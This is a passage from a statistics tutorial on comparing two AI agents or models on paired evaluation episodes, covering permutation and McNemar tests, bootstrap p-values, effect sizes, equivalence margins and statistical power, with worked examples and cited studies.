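If A and B were interchangeable, swapping their scores on any episode would make no difference to how likely the data are. Swapping the two scores changes the sign of the paired difference, so the evaluator can flip signs at random many times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one:

```
d = 200 paired differences                 # +1, 0 or -1
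observed = abs(sum(d))                     # 16
count = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    flips = 200 random signs               # +1 or -1, equally likely
    if abs(sum(flips * d)) >= observed:
        count = count + 1
p = (count + 1) / 10,001                   # about 0.036
```

For success-or-failure scores, this test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test, because the 148 ties stay at zero whatever their sign and the other 52 differences behave like fair coin tosses. Random flipping adds noise of about 0.002 to the p-value with 10,000 rounds. The comparison must use `>=`, because a strict `>` would exclude splits of exactly 34 to 18 and lower the p-value to 0.018.

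The same procedure works for metrics that have no score per episode. For F1, the evaluator swaps the two models' outputs on each episode with probability one half, recomputes both F1 scores and compares their difference with the observed difference. Language researchers usually call this approximate randomization.

### Wilcoxon's test asks a different question

In Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, the evaluator drops the ties, ranks the remaining differences by size regardless of sign, and sums the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. In the example all 52 differences have size 1, so each gets the average rank of 26.5. The ranks where A wins sum to 34 × 26.5 = 901 and those where B wins sum to 18 × 26.5 = 477. Under the null hypothesis, each sum has an expected value of 689 and a standard deviation of 95.5, so A's sum is 2.22 standard deviations above expectation and the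 p-value is 0.027. This matches McNemar's test without the continuity correction, because ranks add no information when every difference has the same size.

With graded scores, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test can favour the model with the lower average. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, which can be false even when their mean is zero. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, A scores 2 points higher than B on 90 episodes and 30 points lower on the other 10. B is better by 1.2 points on average. But the ranks in A's favour sum to 4,095, against 955 for B, and Wilcoxon's test favours A with a p-value below one in a million. A paired t-test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.2, with B ahead.

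Both results are correct, but the tests measure different things. Wilcoxon's test detects that A usually wins, which may matter to an evaluator who cares about the typical episode. But if the reported result is a difference in average scores, the evaluator should test the average.

### Why an interval and a matching test agree

The t-test rejects a zero gap at the 5% level when |*m*| exceeds 1.97 standard errors, where 1.97 is the multiplier for 199 degrees of freedom. The interval *m* ± 1.97 × SE excludes zero under exactly the same condition. Any test of a zero gap can also test some other gap, *δ*, by using (*m* − *δ*) / SE, and the 95% interval contains every gap that the test would not reject at the 5% level. In the example:

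| True gap tested (points) | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | −1.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | −1.96 | 0.051 |
| 16 | −2.24 | 0.026 |

The usual test reports only the first row. The table also shows that a gap of 16 points fits the data exactly as poorly as no gap, and that gaps of 4 and 12 points fit as well as each other. A p-value of 0.026 could also come from a test with 20,000 episodes and a gap of 0.8 points. If the agents disagreed about as often as they do here, the interval would be 0.1 to 1.5 points, which might lead a buyer to a different decision.

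Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, reported both an exact McNemar test and paired bootstrap intervals for robot planners that search for a sequence of actions by predicting its outcome. On two tasks with 144 paired episodes each, they compared replanning after every action with planning once at the start. The McNemar p-value was below 10⁻⁸ on both tasks, so it did not usefully distinguish the two tasks. The bootstrap intervals for the difference ran from 19.4 to 36.1 points on a maze task and from 16.7 to 30.6 points on PushT, a block-pushing task.

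In another of their PushT comparisons, planning once with a larger search succeeded on 27 episodes where replanning failed, and replanning succeeded on 9 where the single plan failed. The exact p-value is 0.0039. For the same counts, the usual paired formula gives a gap of 12.5 points, with an interval from about 4.6 to 20.4.

The agreement is guaranteed only if the test and the interval use the same calculation. If the disagreements in the running example had split 31 to 17 instead of 34 to 18, the Bonett–Price interval, which adds two artificial disagreements before applying the usual formula, would run from 0.1 to 13.7 points and exclude zero. The exact McNemar p-value would be 0.059 and the mid-p value 0.044, so a report that gave this interval with the exact test would appear to contradict itself.

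For this reason Arawjo pairs Bonett–Price with the mid-p form. In his simulations, Wilcoxon's test disagreed with that interval about significance roughly three times as often as the mid-p form did. These disagreements occur near the significance threshold, where neither procedure gives strong evidence, so the evaluator should choose the interval and test in advance and report a borderline result as borderline.

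### Bootstrap p-values

A bootstrap can also produce a p-value, but this requires the gaps that would occur if the true gap were zero. Counting the share of ordinary resampled gaps that are at least as large as the observed 8 points does not give a p-value. Those gaps cluster around the observed gap, so the share would be about half for any data set. In the example it is about 53%.

The evaluator can compute a p-value by subtracting 8 points from each resampled gap, which centres the gaps at zero. The p-value is the fraction of these shifted gaps that are at least 8 points from zero in either direction, which is about 0.03. Subtracting 0.08 from each of the 200 paired differences before resampling gives the same result. Both versions assume that the gaps would have the same spread and shape if the true gap were zero, but the evaluator didn't sample from a population where it is.

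As a shortcut, many researchers instead report the share of resamples in which the weaker model comes out ahead. In the example, B leads in about 1.0% of resamples and ties in another 0.5%. Counting half the ties and doubling the result gives about 0.025, close to the p-value from the centred bootstrap. The doubling is needed because the share covers only one direction.

The shortcut works here because the histogram is symmetric. With a skewed histogram, the shortcut and the centred test can disagree, just as the percentile and basic intervals can. In the earlier skewed example, the percentile interval excluded zero and the basic interval included it. The doubled share would be below 0.05, matching the percentile interval, while a centred test that doubles the smaller tail would not reject, matching the basic interval.

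The share of resamples below zero is half of a p-value under favourable conditions. It can't be read as the probability that B is better without a prior, but it comes close to that probability when the prior carries almost no information. Under the Bayesian t-test that Williams describes, the probability that B is truly better is exactly half the t-test's p-value, or 1.3%. A Bayesian version of McNemar's test, with a uniform prior on A's share of the disagreements, gives about 1.4%, exactly half the mid-p value.

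### How significance tests spread in machine learning

Dietterich's 1998 paper was mainly about false positives when researchers compare learning algorithms on small data sets. According to Williams, it recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can train only once. For those they can train ten times, it recommended splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. McNemar's test on one training run per algorithm cannot account for variation between training runs, so the first recommendation is a compromise for algorithms that take too much compute to train repeatedly.

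Machine translation researchers scored systems with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation. BLEU is computed over the whole test set, so neither the t-test nor McNemar's test applies. Koehn (2004) proposed the paired bootstrap for such scores in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*. He drew 1,000 resamples of the test sentences, scored both systems on each, and declared one better with 95% significance if it scored higher on at least 95% of them.

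To check the method, he trained the same translation program to translate different languages into English and treated the scores on 30,000 sentences as the true scores. He then cut these sentences into smaller test sets. The Spanish system was truly 2.0 points better than the Danish one, and the method detected this on 65 of 100 test sets of 300 sentences. When it compared the Portuguese system with the Danish one, where the true difference was only 0.5 points, the method reached 13 conclusions, one of them wrong.

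Koehn tested the method on nine pairs of systems and several sizes of test set. The conclusions were correct 98% of the time when the winner had won 95% to 97.9% of the resamples, and 88% of the time when it had won 80% to 89.9%. He concluded that the method was fairly accurate and slightly cautious. But all nine pairs had a real difference of 0.5 to 5.1 points, so his experiment could not measure how often the method declares a winner between equal systems. His rule declares either system the winner if it wins 95% of the resamples, so on large test sets it would pick a winner between two equal systems about 10% of the time. In the running example, A wins about 98.5% of the resamples, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, twice the share of resamples that A does not win.

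Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, tested the case that Koehn's experiment left out. They built translation systems that used slightly different but redundant information, so that the systems were essentially equivalent, and compared the first with five others on 2,000 sentences. They computed p-values with approximate randomization and with a bootstrap centred at zero:

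| Compared with system 1 | Approximate randomization | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| System 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| System 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| System 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| System 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap makes false positives more likely and recommended approximate randomization. Following a textbook, they explained that the bootstrap requires the test sentences to represent the whole population, while randomization only tests whether the two sets of scores are interchangeable.

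A simpler explanation is probably that the bootstrap test counted one tail and the randomization test counted both, since every bootstrap p-value in the table is close to half the randomization one. The paper's published bootstrap algorithm takes the absolute value of each resampled difference, subtracts the mean of those values and counts only results above the observed difference. This counts one tail when nearly all the resampled differences have the same sign. The same mistake in the running example would give a p-value of about 0.015 instead of 0.03. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the bootstrap. It also could not have measured a false-positive rate, because its five comparisons share one system and one test set.

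Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, plotted p-values against the size of the observed gain for several tasks, including summarization and grammatical parsing. The points formed curves, and comparisons between systems from the same research group lay on a different curve from comparisons between groups. According to a blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, these curves are only a rediscovery of the basic fact that a p-value comes from the distribution of gaps under the null hypothesis.

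The objection is right about the shape of the curves, but it is also useful to know how far apart they are. Systems from one group are often variants of each other and fail on the same cases, so a small gain can be significant. In the 200-episode example, an 8-point lead gives an exact p-value of 0.00003 if the agents disagree on 16 episodes and about 0.18 if they disagree on 128. So no single threshold, such as "a gain of one point is significant", holds for every pair of models.

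The methods were widely available by 2018, but a survey that year of papers in ACL and TACL, two leading language-processing venues, found that authors routinely ignored or misapplied significance testing (cited in Chandrahas, 2026, *evalci*).

### False positives and power on small test sets

In the most relevant recent simulations, Arawjo generated paired scores for 20 to 100 items, with no true difference between the models to measure false positives and with small to moderate differences to measure power. Each cell of the table lists the false-positive rate and then the power at the 5% level, averaged over his synthetic scenarios.

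| Test | Success or failure | Continuous scores | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0%, 28.4% | | |
| McNemar mid-p | 1.9%, 33.2% | | |
| Sign-flip permutation | 1.0%, 28.4% | 4.8%, 54.1% | 2.7%, 43.2% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7%, 35.4% | 4.8%, 53.7% | 4.1%, 47.2% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8%, 36.9% | 4.9%, 54.2% | 4.7%, 49.2% |
| Bootstrap test | 2.9%, 37.0% | 6.6%, 58.1% | 5.7%, 51.5% |

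For success-or-failure scores, the exact tests are much stricter than the 5% level requires. With 20 items, the exact McNemar test found a significant difference between equal models only 0.3% of the time. This strictness reduces power, so the exact test detected 28.4% of the real differences while the t-test detected 36.9%.

The t-test did better on success-or-failure scores than Williams's warning suggests. Its false-positive rate averaged 2.8% on synthetic data and 4.2% on samples from real benchmarks, and the highest rate in any scenario was 9.0%. With 300 repeats per scenario, a test with a true rate of 5% would reach about 9% in some scenario by chance. The averages include many scenarios in which the models rarely disagree and no test can reject often, so they don't contradict the example with five disagreements in 1,000 episodes. McNemar's test is still the better choice when the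 models disagree on only a handful of episodes.

The bootstrap test had the most power on continuous scores, partly because it rejected the null hypothesis too often. Its false-positive rate on these scores was 7.0% with 20 items and 5.5% with 100. Like the bootstrap interval, it underestimates the uncertainty in small samples.

Arawjo built the no-difference cases for the real data by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item. The sign-flip test assumes that scores are interchangeable in exactly this way, so those results can't show what happens when the assumption fails, for example when the two models have the same average score but one model's scores vary more.

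He recommends the mid-p form of McNemar's test for success-or-failure scores and Wilcoxon's test for graded ones. The mid-p test fits the Bonett–Price interval. Wilcoxon's test is harder to justify, because his recommended interval for graded scores is for the mean difference, and the test can come out in favour of the model with the lower mean. The paired t-test is a better match because it tests the mean difference directly, and in his simulations it had nearly the same error rates and power as Wilcoxon's test.

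### What current software reports

Chandrahas wrote evalci, a Python library released in July 2026 for these comparisons. It reads a table with one row per model and item, and its `compare` function returns the difference, a 95% bootstrap interval and a p-value in one call. For the running example, it would return a difference of 0.080, an interval from about 0.010 to 0.150 and, with the permutation test, a p-value of about 0.036.

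The user can choose between three paired tests:

- The sign-flip permutation test goes through every pattern of signs for up to 12 items and draws patterns at random for more.
- The bootstrap test centres the differences at zero before resampling.
- McNemar's test is exact below 25 disagreements and uses the chi-squared formula with the continuity correction from there on.

The interval is always a bootstrap interval, whichever test the user picks. Only the centred bootstrap test comes close to matching it, so the interval and the p-value can lead to different conclusions near the significance threshold. On a small test set of successes and failures, the interval may exclude zero even when the exact test gives little evidence of a difference. In the earlier example with 4 wins for A, none for B and 16 ties, the percentile interval excludes zero, but the permutation p-value is 0.125 and is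 the better guide.

Chandrahas also used the library on published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so the analysis treated the models' results as independent. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Since models tend to get the same questions wrong, a paired analysis would probably have found more of the gaps significant, which is another reason to publish results for each question.

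*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool for much larger evaluations that recommends a test based on the type of score. It suggests McNemar's test for successes and failures, the paired t-test for continuous scores that look normal, Wilcoxon's test for other continuous scores and for ratings, and a permutation test for complex metrics. The tool checks for normality with a separate test, so whether the evaluator tests the mean difference or the symmetry of the differences around zero can depend on the data. Evaluators who care about the mean should choose a test for it before seeing the data.

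### The case for keeping p-values

The interval gives the result of the matching test and more, so an evaluator might reasonably drop the p-value. Williams goes further and prefers Bayesian estimates. He cites three principles from the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement: a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, it does not measure the size of an effect, and decisions should not rest only on whether it passes a threshold. He adds that with enough data a test can reject the null hypothesis for an arbitrarily small difference.

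A significance test is still worth reporting because it has a declared error rate. An evaluator who decides in advance to release a new model only if p is below 0.05 knows how often that rule would pick a winner between two equal models. The rule also limits the more serious mistake of choosing the worse model, so it is useful even if, as critics argue, two different models are almost never exactly equal and the null hypothesis is therefore almost always false. If B is better than A by a tiny amount, a valid 5% test with equal tails will declare A better no more than about 2.5% of the time. An interval gives the same protection if its coverage is right, which it may not be on small test sets.

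Exact tests don't need a large sample. If the episodes are independent and the models are equally good, the exact McNemar test keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for any number of episodes, because it uses no approximation. The bootstrap has no such guarantee, and its intervals are least reliable when there are few episodes. The tradeoff is that the exact test has low power.

The p-value also measures how strongly the data conflict with a gap of zero. Two intervals can both exclude zero when one p-value is 0.04 and the other is 0.0001, and readers can't always see that difference from the limits. Reporting the actual p-value is therefore more useful than reporting "p < 0.05", and methods that correct for several comparisons need it too. It also helps readers avoid making too much of the 0.05 threshold. With a split of 31 to 17, the exact p-value of 0.059 and the mid-p value of 0.044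 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but both describe the same modest evidence that A is better.

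## Judging how large the difference is

In the running example, agent A leads agent B by 8 points, with an exact p-value of 0.036. The p-value does not measure how large the lead is or how much it matters, as the American Statistical Association warned in its 2016 statement on p-values.

Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, report that the ASA had never before taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. The experts who drafted the statement easily found points of both agreement and intense disagreement. They left out statistical power to keep the text simple, and listed alternatives to p-values, such as confidence intervals and Bayesian methods, without choosing between them. Wasserstein and Lazar add that nothing in the statement is new, and that statisticians had given the same warnings for decades with little effect.

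### Common misreadings of a p-value

Researchers often mistake one minus the p-value for the probability that their method is better. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) quotes a published paper that concludes "at the 90% confidence level" that a new method outperforms its rivals. The 90% is how often the test would find no significant difference if two methods were equally good. It is also a mistake to read a p-value of 0.62 as a 62% chance that two models are equally good.

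Even with a 5% threshold, far more than 5% of announced improvements can be false. Suppose a developer uses that threshold to test 100 new agents against its current one, on 200 episodes each. Ten of them are truly 8 points better, and the other 90 are exactly as good as the current agent. With the disagreement rate of the running example, the test detects about six of the ten better agents and gives a false positive for about two of the 90. Roughly a quarter of the announced improvements are then false. If the ten better agents were only 4 points better, the test would detect about two of them, and more than half of the announced improvements would be false.

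The ASA statement warns that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and that a large p-value is not evidence that there is no difference.

### Small gaps with low p-values and large gaps with high ones

*Comparing Models Using the Training Set*, a section of a textbook by Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson, gives an example of a difference that is statistically significant but tiny. It compares a logistic regression with a neural network on data from the dating site OkCupid, using ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each model on each part in turn after training it on the other nine. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.84 for both models. The neural network's was 0.003 lower on average, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.004 to −0.001. Kuhn and Johnson call the difference "real (but negligible)".

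That interval is slightly too narrow, because the ten differences are not independent. Any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts. Benavoli and colleagues explain that the ordinary t-test therefore gives too many false positives on cross-validation results, and that nobody can estimate the correlation without bias from the results themselves. They use an approximate correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the usual variance of the mean, *s*²/*n*, with

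*s*² × (1/*n* + *n*_test / *n*_train),

where *n* is the number of differences and the last fraction is the size of a test part divided by the size of a training set. For ten folds the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1.45. Applied to the ten published differences, the corrected interval runs from about −0.005 to −0.0004. It still excludes zero, and the difference is still too small for most users to notice.

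More data can also make a small gap significant. Benavoli and colleagues compared two simple classifiers on hepatitis records. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100, but their analysis put the difference in accuracy well within 1 percentage point.

Small tests have the opposite problem. If the evaluator in the running example had stopped after 100 episodes with a split of 17 to 9, A would have had the same 8-point lead, but the exact p-value would have been 0.17 and the interval about −2 to 18. That result would not show that the agents perform equally well, because the interval also contains a lead of 18 points. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of shortening the text that a language model reads, on test sets of 200 examples. They rightly labelled non-significant comparisons "inconclusive"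 and explained that these establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

### Ways to state the size of a gap

An evaluator can describe the gap between A and B in several ways:

| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | 8 points (64% to 72%) |
| Extra successes | one in every 12 or 13 episodes |
| Relative cut in failures | 22% (from 36% to 28%) |
| Relative rise in successes | 12.5% |
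| Cohen's *d* | 0.16 |
| Cohen's *g* | 0.15 |

The relative figures are correct but easy to misuse, because the same 8-point difference can be reported as a 12.5% rise in successes or a 22% cut in failures. The cut in failures matters most when failures are rare. Williams points out that one extra point of accuracy removes a fifth of the errors of a classifier that is 95% accurate, but only a twenty-fifth of the errors of one that is 75% accurate. A report of a relative cut should include both failure rates and an interval. For A and B, the 95% interval for the cut in failures runs from about 3% to 38%.

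The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised *d* and *g* so that researchers could compare effects measured on different scales. For paired scores, *d* is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.080 / 0.505 = 0.16. It equals the t statistic divided by √*n*, so it doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For successes and failures, *g* is the winner's share of the disagreements minus one half, here 34/52 − 0.5 = 0.154. Values from 0.05 to 0.15 count as small, from 0.15 to 0.25 as medium and above 0.25 as large.

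By these labels, A's lead is less than small according to *d* and just medium according to *g*. The conflict gets worse when the number of disagreements changes and the gap stays at 8 points:

| Disagreements in 200 episodes | Split | Cohen's *d* | Cohen's *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 to 0 | 0.29 (small) | 0.50 (large) |
| 52 | 34 to 18 | 0.16 (below small) | 0.15 (medium) |
| 128 | 72 to 56 | 0.10 (below small) | 0.06 (small) |

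A user gets 8 more successes per hundred episodes in every row. Cohen's *g* leaves out the ties, so it measures how one-sided the disagreements are and is a poor guide to how much a user gains. If A alone solves five of 1,000 episodes and B alone solves none, *g* is 0.50, the largest value possible, although the success rates differ by only half a percentage point.

Standardized measures are most useful when the metric has no natural meaning, such as the average log probability that a classifier gives to the right answer. Even then, a label such as "medium" can mislead. On the mouse-video data, Williams found that logistic regression beat a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, with a *d* of 0.53 (medium) and a p-value of about 4 in 100 billion. But the support vector machine's outputs were poorly calibrated as probabilities. After he rescaled all the classifiers' outputs with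 a standard correction, he could no longer tell whether the two were practically different or equivalent.

For success rates and other scores that readers understand, the evaluator should report the difference in the metric's own units, with its interval and both models' scores. Arawjo's software for small evaluations similarly emphasizes intervals and effect sizes, and includes p-values mainly because many journals and conferences expect them.

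### The equivalence margin

To decide whether 8 points is a lot, the evaluator needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter in practice to the user of the result. Suppose a company uses agent B and switching to A would cost money. If the switch pays for itself only when A completes at least two more tasks per hundred, the margin is 2 points.

The evaluator then compares the interval with the margin as well as with zero. With a margin of 2 points:

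| Interval for A's lead (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 3 to 13 | A is better by a useful amount |
| 1 to 15 | A is better, but its lead may be too small to be useful |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | A is better, but not by a useful amount |
| −1.2 to 1.4 | The agents are practically equivalent |
| −2 to 18 | The data don't settle the question |

The running example is in the second row. Its interval shows that A is ahead, but not that A's lead exceeds 2 points.

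According to *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), no margin is uniquely correct, and the choice depends on the analyst's experience. Some researchers base the margin on the noise in the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point rating scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Such a margin is at least explicit, but a difference smaller than the raters' disagreement can still matter to users when it persists over thousands of documents.

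The margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five language models that differ in how they route text through their specialized parts. On loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing such results can usually get the conclusion they prefer, so the margin belongs in the test plan.

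### Testing for equivalence

The standard method is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the gap is zero, while TOST starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the margin, *m*, and requires the data to rule this out. It has three steps:

1. Test whether the data rule out a true gap of +*m* or more, at the 5% level.
2. Test whether they rule out a true gap of −*m* or less, at the 5% level.
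3. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests succeed.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence still can't exceed 5%, because the true gap can't lie beyond both limits at once. For A and B, the 90% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, so they would count as equivalent only with a margin of about 14 points or more.

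*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows how TOST and an ordinary test can seem to disagree. It compares a small audio-adjusting model with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on ratings from 1 to 5, using an equivalence margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero but fits inside the margin, so the data suggest a difference too small to matter by that standard. With a margin of 0.2, TOST would not have shown equivalence.

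*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports a similar result for 12 models. Four models differed significantly between the two languages in paired McNemar tests, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. That margin was chosen to match the tolerance that the benchmark allows in its difficulty levels, which makes sense for checking that the puzzles are about equally hard in both languages. A company choosing a model for Korean customers would probably want a much narrower margin.

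Researchers who have not set a margin in advance sometimes report the narrowest margin at which the data would pass an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and treats the results as exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out effects of at least that size. A wide bound does not establish equivalence, and the paper classes one comparison with a bound of 0.43 standard deviations as inconclusive.

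Claims of equivalence are common for compressed models, which store their internal numbers at lower precision to reduce the memory and computation they need. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims in papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and none released the per-question results for the tasks the claim covered. Two models with similar total scores can differ on many questions. In 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the share of questions on which the two disagreed was typically about five times the gap in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

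These disagreements determine how many episodes an equivalence test needs. Singh calculates

*n* = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × √*D* / *m* )²,

where *D* is the share of episodes on which the models disagree. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the typical share for compressed models is 14%, which gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points. The number is 8,656 for a margin of 1 point and 962 for a margin of 3.

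These numbers give only about 60% power when the true gap is zero, not the 80% Singh describes. The formula allows for the observed gap missing the margin at one end, but it can miss at either end. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power and raises the requirement on MMLU from 2,164 to about 3,000 questions. For two agents that disagree as often as A and B do, establishing equivalence within 2 points would take nearly 5,600 episodes, and more if the true gap were not exactly zero.

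### The Bayesian version

Bayesian statisticians call the range between −*m* and +*m* the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. They compute a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value of the true gap is given the data and the prior, and divide it into three parts: A practically better, the two practically equivalent, and B practically better. Benavoli and colleagues accept a conclusion if its probability exceeds 0.95 and otherwise make no decision. They derive this threshold by treating a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as no decision, which makes a decision worthwhile only if the risk of error is below 5%.

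For A and B with a margin of 2 points, a Bayesian t-test gives a 95.3% probability that A is practically better, 4.4% that the agents are equivalent and 0.3% that B is practically better. A therefore counts as practically better under the Bayesian rule, even though the 95% interval reaches down to 1 point, below the margin. The two rules differ because the 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the Bayesian rule allows 5% in total. Williams's model for success-or-failure data, which uses a slightly different prior, gives a probability of almost exactly 95%. The evidence that A is practically better is therefore borderline. An evaluator should choose the rule beforehand and report the probability itself.

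Williams's comparison of logistic regression with a small neural network on the mouse videos was inconclusive. The probability that the network was practically better was 0.014, that the two were equivalent 0.660, and that logistic regression was practically better 0.326. The ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.38, which many authors would report as "no significant difference". The three probabilities are more informative because they almost rule out the network being practically better and leave about a one-in-three chance that logistic regression is.

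His metric there was a log probability, which has no obvious margin, so he used a common default of 0.1 standard deviations of the paired differences. That default is a poor choice for success rates. It would be 5 points in the running example and wider if the agents disagreed more often, but how often they disagree doesn't change how large a gap matters to a user.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, for a total of 540 comparisons, with a margin of 1 point:

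| Ordinary test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

About three in ten of the significant differences were not clearly large enough to matter. More than three quarters of the non-significant results were undecided rather than equivalent. Of the 74 cases of equivalence, 40 came from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it.

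Benavoli and colleagues present these results as a reason to abandon significance tests, but with the prior they use, the posterior is numerically the same as the distribution behind the corrected t-test. The improvement comes from adding a margin, and an evaluator who compares an ordinary interval with the same margin will reach similar conclusions. The Bayesian version outputs a direct probability, which is easier to explain and to combine with costs, but the evaluator has to defend a prior. The choice of prior matters most on small test sets.

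### How many episodes it takes

An evaluator can use the margin to plan the size of a test. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The number of episodes is therefore

*n* = (2.80 × *s* / gap)², with *s* = √(*D* − gap²).

If the true gap is 8 points and the agents disagree on 26% of episodes, *s* is 0.504 and *n* is 311. Solving the formula for the gap gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a test with a given number of episodes has 80% power to detect. For 200 episodes it is 2.80 times the standard error of 3.6 points, or about 10 points. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take about 5,100 episodes. To show that a true lead of 8 points exceeds a margin of 2, the evaluator replaces the gap in the denominator with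 8 − 2 = 6 points, which gives about 550 episodes.

Several popular power calculators are designed for two separate samples and report the number of episodes per model. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that multiplying this number by one minus the correlation between the models' scores, to account for pairing, gives about half the episodes the test needs. In the running example, it would give 156 instead of 311.

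The gap in the formula should come from the margin or from earlier studies, not from the gap just observed. With 200 episodes, power is 61% if the true gap is 8 points, but the interval for A's lead also includes 1 point, where power would be 6%, and 15 points, where it would be 99%. Power calculated from the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value, and a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives power of about 50%.

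Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on millions of answers and found that the randomness in each model's answers typically added more noise to the difference than the choice of questions did. Averaging several answers per question can therefore also raise power considerably, without new test cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller in which more answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Adding questions instead would have required about three times as many to get the same reduction.

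### How much power published comparisons have

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, made the first broad survey of power in language processing. They collected claims of improvement on GLUE, then a standard set of language tasks, and estimated from earlier results how often the models would agree. Only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with a predicted power of at least 80%. Power was lowest on the smallest test sets. MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, had 1,725 cases and a minimum detectable effect of 1.6 points, but the average claimed improvement on it was 0.6 points. Card and colleagues suggested no longer using such datasets to compare models.

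GLUE is now obsolete, but newer tests have similar problems. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and classed 11 as unresolved, including every pair less than 2 points apart. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if the test is large enough to detect a true gap of the observed size with 80% power. For a single pair, this requires a p-value below about 0.005, so some unresolved gaps are significant at the usual 5% level. A's lead over B would be one of them.

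Safety tests have especially low power because harmful answers are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight test suites to detect the difference between a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. Power ranges from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,680 prompts per model with the same one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and about 4,670 with a two-sided test. A paired analysis might need fewer, because the calculation treats the two models' answers as independent. But even 2,100 prompts would produce only about 21 harmful answers from the worse model.

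### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

A test with low power misses most real differences, and it also overstates the ones it finds. In the running example, where only gaps of about 7 points or more are significant, the overstatement shrinks as power grows:

| True gap (points) | Power | Average size of the significant gaps | Significant results that favour the wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
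| 2 | 9% | 8.7 | 7% |
| 4 | 20% | 9.0 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 61% | 10.2 | almost none |

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin analysed both problems in a 2014 paper. An exaggerated size is a type M error (for magnitude) and a reversed direction is a type S error (for sign). The average significant gap is about 9 points whether the true gap is 2 or 4, so the size of a significant gap on a small test is a poor guide to the true size. Card and colleagues warn that the exaggeration affects a whole field if researchers publish only significant results, because readers then see mostly studies that overestimated the gap by chance.

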